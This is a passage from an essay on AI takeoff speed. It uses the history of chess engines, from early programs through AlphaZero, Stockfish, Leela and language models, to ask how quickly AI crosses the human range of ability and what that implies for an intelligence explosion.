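The essay does not forecast how fast AI will improve, but Scott Alexander spelled out what it implies in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Someone who expects AI to match a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might predict that it will match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If Yudkowsky's drawing is right, AI could reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Alexander had found this convincing and thought that Go confirmed it, because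 the best Go program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an eleven-year-old in 1997 and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Then he saw Grace's figures for chess and other games, which were evidence against it.

The drawing suggests that machines should spend a long time below human level and then pass through the human range quickly. AI Impacts estimates that chess machines spent about zero years below beginner level and about 49 years in the human range.

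The zero is weak evidence because mice and chimpanzees don't play chess and so can't be placed on the rating scale. Alexander also suspects that the worst human players are already about as bad as anyone can be. Chess ratings therefore can't show whether the human range is small compared with the gap between mice and people. The 49 years are better evidence, because they show that developers can need a long time to get a machine through the human range.

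### Better designs and better copies

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace used chess to argue that AI would cross the human range of intelligence slowly. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) attacked the reasoning behind a fast crossing, arguing that the smartest people may have better copies of the same brain design rather than a better design.

Grace imagines a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical, although some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank needs only an afternoon's work, because it already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car requires. The first car ever to reach two miles an hour was two centuries of engineering away from such speeds. Someone building a car from scratch would therefore be wrong to conclude from the yard that their car will be very fast soon after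 it reaches two miles an hour.

A single chess engine design can cover most of the human range. Houdini 3 played worse than an average person when it ran slowly enough and better than Carlsen at full speed, using the same code. Yet programmers took more than fifty years to get from the first complete chess program to Houdini, so comparing its slow and fast copies would have been a very poor way to predict how soon the weak programs of the 1960s would lead to a world champion.

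The same example shows how AI could still cross the human range quickly. Anyone who has the slow copy of Houdini can make it stronger than Carlsen by running it on a faster computer. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that AI developers might likewise find it easy to make better copies of one design. Grace replied that the best AI at any time is the best one people have managed to build, and that it would be strange for a well-funded project to leave an easily fixed fault in it. That reply seems right for an established field like computer chess, but it is less reassuring about a new design that a small team first tries on a small computer.

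AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains why people would differ a good deal in intelligence however hard intelligence is to improve. Harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, and natural selection removes them. The resulting spread depends on how often mutations occur, how much damage they do and how strongly selection favours intelligence, not on how hard it would be to engineer a better brain. Large differences between people are therefore weak evidence about whether AI is easy or hard to improve.

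This argument also limits what gradualists can claim. AI Impacts says very little about the pace of AI follows from human variation alone. The evidence for a slow crossing of the human range is the time machines took, not the 2,082 points between a beginner and Carlsen.

Alexander usually likes explanations based on mutations, but he thought this one left too much out. It explains why people differ, but a mouse still seems much further from an average person than an average person is from Einstein. He offered several other ways to reconcile that impression with Grace's data.

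### Why were ordinary players so easy to match?

Brains may be badly suited to chess. Alexander imagines a child with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks. It does a couple of operations a second, no matter how fast the computer running the game is. Most people may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, while masters may have learned to use more of the brain's power. Some masters say they simply see patterns on the board, as other people see a tree in a painting made of dots.

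This explanation fits chess very well. It accounts for why the Bernstein program could match a human beginner on a 1957 computer and why Microchess needed only 1,024 bytes. Alexander doubted that it worked more generally, because self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers, even though driving relies on recognising objects and controlling movement, which brains evolved to do.

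For takeoff, it matters whether scientific research is more like chess or more like driving. Yudkowsky's essay suggests that it is like chess. He writes that humans evolved to chase deer and argue over the meat, and he compares Einstein's physics to the fastest car ever made entirely of jelly. But if human brains are so badly suited to research, people may differ as widely in research as they do in chess, and AI could take a long time to progress from mediocre research to great research. Yudkowsky's low opinion of the brain is therefore in tension with the idea that AI will cross the human range quickly.

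Another possibility is that machines were superhuman at some parts of the task and subhuman at others, and only their average happened to fall in the human range. Chess programs were certainly uneven. After Deep Blue's victory, people could still exploit computers' weaknesses with "anti-computer" strategies, and teams of a human and a computer could beat either alone. Kurt Dietrich, a reader of Alexander's essay, added that the best engines of 2017 still misjudged some fortresses, positions that the weaker side can hold indefinitely.

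Alexander was surprised that such averages land in the human range so often. Another reader, alexsloat, replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, so nobody organises a match at compiling spreadsheets. If so, lists of tasks on which machines spent decades near human level partly reflect which tasks people thought worth watching. This is a fair objection to generalising from board games, but it doesn't change how long computers took to cross the human range in chess, and unevenness alone doesn't explain why that took 49 years.

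Alexander's last suggestion was that the everyday view is right and the human range is enormous. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach 20 and continued at the same rate of four points a year, it would need another 45 years to match Einstein.

He looked for physical evidence and found numbers that could support either drawing. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger by ratio (five times against three), while the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger by subtraction (5 against 2).

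Even an enormous human range would not guarantee a slow takeoff. Humans evolved from apes in a short time, so Alexander reasoned that if the gap in intelligence was huge, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to a hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He also noted that this did not match the experience of chess programmers, who had to work hard for each better engine.

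### Two ways to compare three players

People who accept the same chess ratings still disagree about which gaps are large, so sharing a scale doesn't avoid the trouble with brain sizes. In an online discussion of the breadth of human ability, one participant claimed that the gap between Carlsen and a median player was 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median player and a very weak one. Another participant used almost the same ratings and found that the larger gap was less than twice the smaller.

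An average player rated 1500 is 700 Elo points above a beginner rated 800. Carlsen, at 2882, is 1,382 points above the average player, which is about twice as large a gap.

The gaps can also be measured in odds. With a lead of 700 rating points, the average player should score 10^(700/400), or about 56, points for each point the beginner scores. With a lead of 1,382 rating points, Carlsen should score 10^(1382/400), or about 2,850, points for each point the average player scores. The second ratio is about 51 times the first.

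The choice also changes how the human range looks when drawn. The table shows the three players on a line from 0% to 100%, then shows the line redrawn with an imaginary engine rated 700 points above Carlsen.

| Player | Elo line ending at Carlsen | Odds line ending at Carlsen | Elo line ending at the engine | Odds line ending at the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average player | 34% | 0.03% | 25% | under 0.001% |
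| Carlsen | 100% | 100% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Engine | – | – | 100% | 100% |

On the odds line that ends at Carlsen, the beginner and the average player are almost in the same place and Carlsen is far away, as Hofstadter thought Einstein should be. Adding the engine puts every human in the first 2% of the line, which looks like Yudkowsky's drawing, even though nobody's ability has changed. An odds scale places anyone well ahead of the others far away from them, so it can support either side, depending on who is included.

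The participant who preferred Elo argued that consecutive gaps on a scale should add up. If a player gains 50 points from solving puzzles and another 50 from studying openings, it is natural to say that both together brought twice the improvement of one. But each gain multiplies the player's odds of winning by 1.33, and both together multiply them by 1.78, so measured in odds, doing both would count as only 1.33 times as good as doing one. The other participant replied that Elo is just the logarithm of the odds and that the odds were the real quantity.

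For drawings, the argument for Elo seems better. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* explains that psychologists who study chess also treat it as an interval scale, on which equal differences count as equal. But neither unit measures how hard it is to build a machine that plays at a given level, which is what matters for takeoff. Years of progress come closer to measuring that. At 50 points a year, machines needed 14 years to get from the beginner to the average player and nearly 28 more to reach Carlsen. The early ratings are too poor to trust those two figures separately, but neither way of drawing the line shortens the total.

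### How much of the range is practice?

A chess champion has had far more practice than a beginner, so they differ in more than their brains. According to *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, a post written partly in reply to Grace, Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five. He reached a rating of 2882 at 23. If he started at about beginner level, he crossed the whole human range with a single brain in about 18 years, less than half the time machines took.

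The post distinguishes learning ability from competence. People read, listen and think at broadly similar speeds, so their learning ability may vary little, but their competence varies enormously with what they have spent their lives doing. A mouse, by contrast, could not learn chess however long it tried. On this view, Yudkowsky can be right that human brains are nearly alike and Grace can be right about the range of chess skill, because the first claim is about learning ability and the second is about competence.

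The evidence from chess is against a strong version of this view, which holds that most people could learn anything the best people can learn if they really tried. Research Live's *10,000 hours to genius theory questioned* reports a study in which top players had practised for between 832 and 24,284 hours. About 13% of intermediate players had practised more than the top players' average. Researchers who combined 88 studies wrote on the website of the broadcaster SBS that deliberate practice explained 26% of the variation in skill at games such as chess.

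Measured intelligence explains even less of the variation in chess skill. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* combines earlier studies and finds an average correlation of 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. The sample was 19 studies with about 1,800 participants, according to MSUToday's *study links intelligence and chess skill*. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. In the rough comparison of brains with chess programs described earlier, Grace supposed that intelligence might account for half the variation in chess performance, which now looks much too high.

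If players' ratings have a standard deviation of 300 points, a correlation of 0.24 implies that someone four standard deviations above average in intelligence should play about 290 points better than an average person. At 50 points a year, machines would cover that distance in about six years, not 49. This is only an illustration, and it probably understates the effect of intelligence, because people who find chess very difficult are less likely to be in studies of chess players. The 26% figure for practice has the same problem, since it comes from people who already play. Practice must matter far more over the whole distance from beginner to champion, because beginners have had hardly any.

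Learning speed would be a better test of Yudkowsky's claim about brains. In an experiment from the 1960s, monkeys took 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Chimpanzees took 1,310, children aged four to six took 760, and the best humans took 138. The gap between the children and the best humans (622 trials) is nearly as large as the gap between the monkeys and the children (710), and it is much larger as a ratio. These results don't fit well with a scale on which all humans are crowded together, but one old experiment with young children at the low end of the human range can't settle the matter.

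AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may differ from chess because training may matter less to it. The human range would then be narrower, and AI would cross it faster. But most of the jobs that people worry about AI taking also depend on years of training. Einstein studied physics for years before he changed it. An AI that replaces a leading scientist has to acquire that competence somehow, and chess programs acquired theirs through decades of programmers' work. But if a machine can do the practising itself, the part of the range that comes from practice may be a very poor guide to how long AI will take to cross it.

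### The player who thought he was at the top

Yudkowsky returned to chess in November 2025 with *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story about Mr. Humman, a small-town player who believes he has learned everything important about chess. He therefore places himself in a "top tier" where nobody is really better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master rated 2400. Tessa, a young woman from the town, points out that he would need a rating of 2330 to have that chance. Humman loses, blames luck, and offers to become the master's playing partner.

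Humman says that a single number can't capture a player's strengths and weaknesses. Tessa answers that Elo doesn't require everyone to play the same way. It works because if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. She adds that stronger players find better moves in most positions, though not in all. Humman then argues that intelligence isn't a single line either. Tessa replies that this argument would also prove that a person is no smarter than a squirrel. Humman answers that language and abstract thought make people smarter than squirrels, but also put humans in the top tier, so nothing can be truly smarter than a human.

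The story is about how much room there is above human ability, and has little to do with how quickly AI will get there. But it relies on a wide human range, at least in results. The master would waste his time listening to Humman's advice, although their brains have the same parts. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that the two brains are close in design, but it makes that closeness weaker evidence that AI will pass quickly from one player's level to the other's.

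Some readers thought the defence of Elo was too simple, and one cited a 2020 paper by DeepMind researchers that compares games to spinning tops. A player's height on the top represents strength. Stronger players beat weaker ones, but players at the same height can have styles that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. These cycles become less common near perfect play. Humman is therefore right that styles matter, but they matter mostly between players of similar strength, and his strength is nowhere near the master's.

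Another reader described two programs that never turn a won position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss. One sets traps for its opponents and beats every human. The other offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn, so it might never get a rating above 1000 if chess is a draw. Both play without error in one sense, so a rating shows how well players do against others rather than how much they understand.

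Many of the replies were about Humman himself. One critic wrote that informed people who disagree with Yudkowsky argue about how AI systems are trained and how fast they will improve, and that none of them deny that a machine could be smarter than a person. Another reader described a colleague who builds software with language models and reasons much as Humman does. The critic seems right about the takeoff debate. Gradualists like Grace and Christiano don't need to claim that humans are near the top of any scale, and Grace makes no such claim in her post on rocket cars.

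### From one skill to general ability

Chess may show a wide human range partly because it is the kind of task people enjoy comparing themselves on. In the discussion about Elo and odds, one participant suggested that the mental tasks we find interesting usually require a minimum of ability that some people have and others lack. We would find a task dull if everybody could do it easily, and we would rarely think of one that nobody could do. On a task that requires such a minimum, a mouse, a chimpanzee and many humans all score about zero, while the best humans score far higher.

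The examples that AI Impacts collected fit this pattern. In one year's Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The range is much narrower in running, which almost everyone can do. The fastest sprinters are only about twice as fast as mediocre ones. In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler also found that, for abilities with natural units of measurement, the best person in a thousand often did only two or three times as well as the worst.

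A wide range of chess skill is roughly what we should expect even if human brains differ very little. The range still matters for takeoff, because the tasks that would make AI most powerful are also hard. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, which found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Productivity depends on luck, equipment and colleagues as well as ability, but research looks more like chess than running in how widely people's performance varies.

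A single skill also isn't enough to measure general ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) discusses the habit of placing humans and machines on one line of intelligence. A chess program plays far better than we do, but it falls below us on that line because it can do almost nothing else. An AI that becomes generally capable has to pass through the human range in many skills, and that range is wide in some skills and narrow in others.

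Language models have since provided a more direct test. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay treated GPT-2 (2019) as roughly equal to a chimpanzee and GPT-4 (2023) as already above the village idiot. The drawing then seemed to imply an AI at Einstein's level within about a year. That did not happen, and AI did not reach even gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad until 2025. These comparisons are very loose, but they suggest that general AI is crossing the human range over several years, far more slowly than Alexander's single day but far faster than chess programs did.

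## Do AlphaZero and later learning systems overturn the forty-year figure?

In December 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and passed a champion engine after four hours of training. Although it crossed the whole human range in an afternoon, this doesn't make the forty or fifty years of earlier progress irrelevant, because those years are how long the whole field took to build better and better systems, not how long one system trained. Judging by ratings, AlphaZero put chess at most about a year ahead of its trend, while a closely related program put Go about ten years ahead.

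### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero's neural network and tree search improve each other.

The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move, which measures how promising the move looks, and a value v between −1 and 1, which predicts the result of the game. The network's settings start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

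AlphaZero chooses moves using a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the method that had improved Go programs after 2006. It explores 800 lines of play from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not tried much. It then counts how often it tried each first move. These counts are a better guide than the network's initial ratings because they reflect what happens several moves later.

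AlphaZero plays both sides of a whole game in this way, picking moves in proportion to the counts. The rules then settle the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's settings θ to make the following quantity smaller:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities p get closer to the proportions π from the search. The third penalizes large network weights, and c sets the strength of that penalty.

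Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search then tries them 160, 560 and 80 times. Those counts are 20%, 70% and 10% of the total, so training shifts the network towards the second move. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and AlphaZero went on to win, training also raises that value. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which become the network's new training targets.

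AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, a network shaped like the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of games. They gave it no openings, piece values or human games. It found the twelve most popular human openings by itself.

### Four hours on 5,000 processors

AlphaZero trained for nine hours and 700,000 steps, playing 44 million games against itself. It passed Stockfish 8, the 2016 TCEC champion, after four hours and 300,000 steps. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, to play the games and 64 newer TPUs to train the network, though the journal version of the paper gives 16 instead of 64.

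Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 hours of processor time, so a single TPU would have needed more than two years to play the same games. AlphaZero had played about 19 million games by the time it passed Stockfish. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero needed roughly a hundred lifetimes of practice. It finished in hours because it played many games in parallel.

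DeepMind then played the trained program against Stockfish 8 in a hundred games. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72, a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. Stockfish had no opening book and only one gigabyte of memory for 64 processor threads. It had exactly one minute for each move, although its developers had written it to save time for difficult positions. The version used was a year old. AlphaZero also ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use.

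Silver, Hubert and colleagues answered most of these complaints with a longer match, reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC final, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against the newest development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, as well as matches that started from the openings used at TCEC.

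The hardware complaint cannot be settled cleanly, because the two programs need different kinds of chip. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million, but AlphaZero did far more calculation on each one. The second match still makes it hard to argue that AlphaZero won only because Stockfish was badly set up. AlphaZero's apparent lead was also half as large as in the first match, since its score of 57% corresponds to 52 rating points.

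### Which clock matters for takeoff?

AlphaZero crossed the human range about 100,000 times as fast as the field did, if we compare its four hours of training with the field's 49 years. But nobody could have trained it in 1957. If chips double in speed every two years, the same four-hour run would have taken nearly six months on 5,000 chips from 1997, and nearly 500 years on 5,000 chips from 1977. Even these figures are too low, because no one then made chips designed for neural networks.

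AlphaZero also came after a long series of weaker programs that learned to evaluate positions. Silver and colleagues list several. NeuroChess, from 1995, won 13% of its games against an ordinary free program. KnightCap reached master level around 2000. In 2009 Meep, which started from random settings and trained by self-play, beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. Giraffe reached a similar standard by self-play in 2015, and DeepChess learned to play like a strong grandmaster from human games in 2016.

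Learning programs took about 22 years to get from NeuroChess to AlphaZero. This was faster than the main forty-year climb but still took decades, and anyone following the research could see the progress. The earlier learning programs had more help than AlphaZero, because they all used alpha-beta search with refinements that people had developed over many years.

Governments and the public mostly see finished systems, so the field's pace of progress matters more to them than the speed of any one training run. A training run can be very fast without surprising anyone if each finished system is only slightly better than the last. For developers, training speed matters too, because they may have only a few hours to test a system while it is still weaker than people and to stop if something looks wrong.

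Training time also matters when developers apply an existing method to something new. DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design for shogi, and AlphaZero passed the champion shogi program after about two hours of training. DeepMind did not have to repeat the decades of work on hardware and learning methods, so it would be a mistake to expect AI to need another forty years for each new skill. But shogi, like chess, is an easy case because a computer can simulate it perfectly.

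### Did the best engine jump?

AlphaZero's lead of 52 to 100 points over Stockfish 8 equals one to two years of progress at 50 points a year. Stockfish 8 was already a year old, so AlphaZero was at most a year ahead of the trend. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a smaller jump than Rybka's in 2008.

The rating probably understates the advance because, as Silver and colleagues point out, frequent draws compress the rating differences between top engines. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth as much thinking time. Computing power in chess grew by about 38% a year, so a tenfold reduction equals about seven years of that growth. Some of the reduction came from the TPUs rather than better software, and nobody has measured how much.

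DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so the best engine that people could use didn't improve in 2017. Volunteers built an open-source version, Leela Chess Zero (Leela), from the published description and lent their computers to play its training games. In TCEC's fourteenth season, Leela started in the lower divisions and reached the final, where it lost to Stockfish by one point, according to *Season 15 superfinal, games 91-100* (2019), a blog report on the next final. *TCEC15*, a paper on Season 15, reports that Leela won that final by 53½ to 46½.

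Leela and Stockfish have met in most of the finals since. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results of the finals Stockfish won. The table shows some of these results and Stockfish's 2019 loss, with each score converted into a rating lead.

| Final ended | Stockfish's score against Leela | Stockfish's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 50½ out of 100 | 3 |
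| May 2019 | 46½ | −24 |
| July 2020 | 53½ | 24 |
| August 2021 | 56 | 42 |
| November 2022 | 58½ | 60 |
| October 2023 | 52 | 14 |
| January 2025 | 58½ | 60 |
| September 2025 | 57½ | 53 |

The two engines have very different designs, but neither has led the other by much more than a year's normal progress in these matches. In July 2020, two and a half years after AlphaZero appeared, Stockfish won the final with a hand-written evaluation function. Traditional chess programming had kept up with the new method for longer than the 2017 headlines suggested.

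Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network the next month. Leela's large network needs a graphics processor to run well, but Stockfish's is small, and most of its calculation can be reused from one position to the next because a typical move changes only a few squares. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on millions of positions that a moderately deep search had already scored. It therefore learned to approximate the search's scores in less time.

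The new version of Stockfish, which used a neural network, examined about half as many positions per second as the old one, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. It was still about 90 points stronger in two tests totalling 100,000 games. One forum user guessed in *SPCC*, a discussion of early tests, that the old version would need about three years to catch up. That guess is near the top of the one to three and a half years that the rating lists imply for the whole change. When the developers deleted the handwritten evaluation in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

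AlphaZero's method also indirectly improved Stockfish, now the leading engine. Since version 14 in 2021, Stockfish has combined a traditional search with an evaluation function trained partly on positions scored by Leela, which learned through self-play.

Stockfish has won every TCEC season since the eighteenth, in 2020. It beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41 in the final that ended in April 2026, for which Leela did not qualify. Some of Leela's supporters and critics still argue about whether Leela or Stockfish has had better hardware. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026), one forum user counted 174,080 graphics cores for Leela and called the comparison unfair to Stockfish, while another thought Stockfish's run of victories might reflect better hardware. Counting cores can't settle the argument, because a graphics core does much less than a processor core.

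### Why Go was different

In the September 2021 chat, Christiano first thought that DeepMind's Go programs had been about five years ahead of the competition, then raised this to about ten after reworking the numbers. Christiano and colleagues preserve both calculations. Christiano calls the program AlphaZero, but the graph he used comes from DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program published two months before AlphaZero.

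Christiano's first calculation used stones, the handicap unit in Go. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero gained about eight more. Allowing for the years that had passed, AlphaGo Zero was seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed about three of those stones to extra computing power, which left a lead of perhaps six years. He then subtracted a little more because he thought DeepMind's ratings exaggerated the gap.

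The second calculation used Elo ratings directly.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best program of 2012 | 3,200 points |
| Earlier rate of progress | 200 points a year |
| Progress since 2012 at that rate | 16 years' worth |
| Minus the five years that had passed | 11 years ahead |
| Minus at least two years for faster hardware during play, and some for exaggerated ratings | 7 to 9 years ahead |

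Christiano later added a note that his best guess was about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He didn't explain this last increase. By his estimate, Go had a jump of roughly ten years, which chess ratings never showed.

Shogi seems to fall in between. AlphaZero won 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo, a lead of about 400 Elo points. Elmo and similar programs had only recently begun to beat human champions.

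The same method produced a small jump in chess and large ones in shogi and Go, probably in part because chess engines were already too close to their ceiling for a large jump. The small jump in chess is therefore weak evidence that such methods bring only small advances.

Christiano explains this by saying that few people had worked on Go. He concedes that AI would improve AI extremely fast if the process resembled AlphaZero, but he doubts that people will neglect such important work. He did suggest, though, that if AI that improves itself were like Go, the field could grow from a few individuals to ten billion dollars of spending within a few years, and progress would be faster than the earlier trend implied.

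### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero also restarted the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson over "foom", Yudkowsky's nickname for an intelligence explosion. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the program was evidence for his side, although it was not a general AI and did not redesign itself.

Hanson had argued that no single project would get far ahead of the others, because an AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge about each field and many specialised parts supplied by different companies. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge that Go players built up over centuries, and played better without it. A single laboratory had built it, using one network where the original AlphaGo had two. It reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play.

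Yudkowsky was also struck by how quickly computer Go as a whole had advanced. In about two years, programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that nobody bothered to hold such matches. He had expected such speed mainly from AI that improves itself, and wrote that he would have lost money betting against it in Go and that "reality held a more extreme position than I did". He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but replied that people had needed centuries to learn it under the same rules.

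Hanson answered that the dispute was much broader, over whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across as many tasks as the whole economy contains. He doubted that it could, though he agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's. Computer scientists already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero another of these tools and saw no reason to think it was nearly the last one needed. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, so he expected a general AI to be complicated too. He thought progress, averaged over all fields, had been so slow that human-level AI might take centuries.

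Hanson was right that one good tool for board games is little evidence about the whole economy. AlphaGo Zero could not play chess until DeepMind generalised the algorithm and trained a new network. Leela also weakens Yudkowsky's point about single laboratories. He had said that others might be unable to copy DeepMind because they lacked its chips or expertise, but Leela's volunteer developers matched the best chess engine about fourteen months after the AlphaZero paper appeared.

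Yudkowsky's point about simplicity has held up better. One reader who leaned towards Hanson wrote at the time that he would change his mind if AI systems kept gaining abilities without becoming more complicated. Language models have since come close to this. A single network trained mainly to predict text can write programs, translate and play chess without a separate part for each task. Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long.

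### Chess without search, and without being built for chess

AlphaZero still searched tens of thousands of positions a second. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to choose moves without looking ahead. It learned from positions scored by Stockfish. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a survey of chess-playing AI, gives the network's rating as 2895, while *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) puts it at 2682 from games against weakened versions of Stockfish. Both ratings are at grandmaster level, but the network reached that level by imitating an engine built on decades of chess programming.

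General language models are a more interesting test, because their developers did not build them to play chess. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people matched it against Stockfish, and The Spectator describes a "cascade of elementary blunders and illegal moves". ChatGPT couldn't reliably follow the rules, which puts it at or below beginner level.

Later ratings vary widely with the test. Chess.com, FIDE and the organizers of these contests use different scales. Each figure in the table is on its original scale except the last, which is an estimated FIDE rating.

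| Date | Model | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 1750 | *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 1686 | Chessdom |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1869 | a public leaderboard |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 2132 | a public leaderboard |

The 2025 figure comes from a contest in which models received the game only as text, had no tools, and got no help avoiding illegal moves. Banning tools is essential, since a model that can run other programs could get its moves from Stockfish. Yet *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated o3, set to low reasoning effort, at only about 758 when it played a weakened engine. Magnus Carlsen guessed that o3's rating was about 1200. The three estimates for this one model span more than 900 points, almost half the human range.

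The April figure comes from Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The November figure is from Chess Bench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, where models get the position as text along with the moves so far. They may retry once after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games, so the margin of error is about 200 points either way. It did better at medium reasoning effort than at high, probably by chance.

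A separate test gives some support to this rating. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports that QUEEN, a language model trained specifically for chess, reached 2697 on the scale of the chess site Lichess. QUEEN's expected score of 94.6% against a Gemini model implies a rating of about 2200 for the Gemini model. That is close to the 2243 that Chess Bench LLM gives Gemini 4 Carbon on the same scale, before converting to FIDE.

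If general language models were rated about 800 in late 2022 and 2132 in November 2026, they covered nearly two-thirds of the human range in four years. They gained about 330 points a year, roughly seven times as fast as chess programs did. Specialised machines took about 25 years to reach a similar level, which Belle did in 1982. But if GPT-3.5 Turbo really played at 1750 in 2023, most of the gain came almost at once, and progress since then has averaged only about 125 points a year. The ratings are too inconsistent to show which account is right.

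Language models have not yet crossed the human range in chess, as Carlsen's peak is about 750 points above the best of these estimates. Targeted training can close the gap much faster. QUEEN's developers repeatedly used search to find better moves and trained the model on the results. The model gained 915 points in seven rounds, although its rating fell in one of them. At the historical rate of 50 points a year, the same gain would have taken chess programmers about 18 years. QUEEN's developers were faster because they started with a capable language model and strong chess engines, neither of which existed when the first chess programs began to improve.

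## Can the chess record say anything about AI that improves itself?

People designed the chess engines in the record, and their brains worked no faster in 2006 than in 1957. An intelligence explosion would happen because AI systems took over the design work, so the record contains no full example of the feedback loop that the fast view depends on. Steady progress by human programmers can't show that AI would also improve steadily once it was improving itself.

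Chess can still help answer a narrower question, which is how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Whether a feedback loop speeds up or dies out depends on this rate, and chess has unusually good data on it. The best estimate from chess engines implies that a loop would fall just short of speeding up, but fairly small changes to the estimation method reverse that result.

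### A trend that depends on human researchers

Yudkowsky made a general form of the objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Kurzweil had a graph of Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in computing power, that continued at the same rate past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky had once asked him why chips would keep improving at the old pace when minds that powerful could design them. He thinks the pace depends on the engineers rather than on the passage of time.

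Economists call this kind of objection the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down, economists noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the Federal Reserve stopped trying, to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect inflation and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded in 1976 that a trend may not continue when whatever produces it changes. Chess engines gained about 50 points a year with human programmers, but that rate is a poor guide to what programmers would achieve if each new engine made them faster.

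Yudkowsky illustrates this with a calculation about chips. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers run on those computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 because they now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes 4.5. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, at which point the speed is infinite.

He also writes this as an equation,

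y′ = e^y

where y is the total thinking time the researchers have had and e^y is the speed of their computers. The solution is y = −log(c − t), so the speed is 1/(c − t), which goes to infinity when the time t reaches the constant c. With the same starting speed this happens after about 26 months instead of 36, because the researchers speed up continuously and don't have to wait for each doubling.

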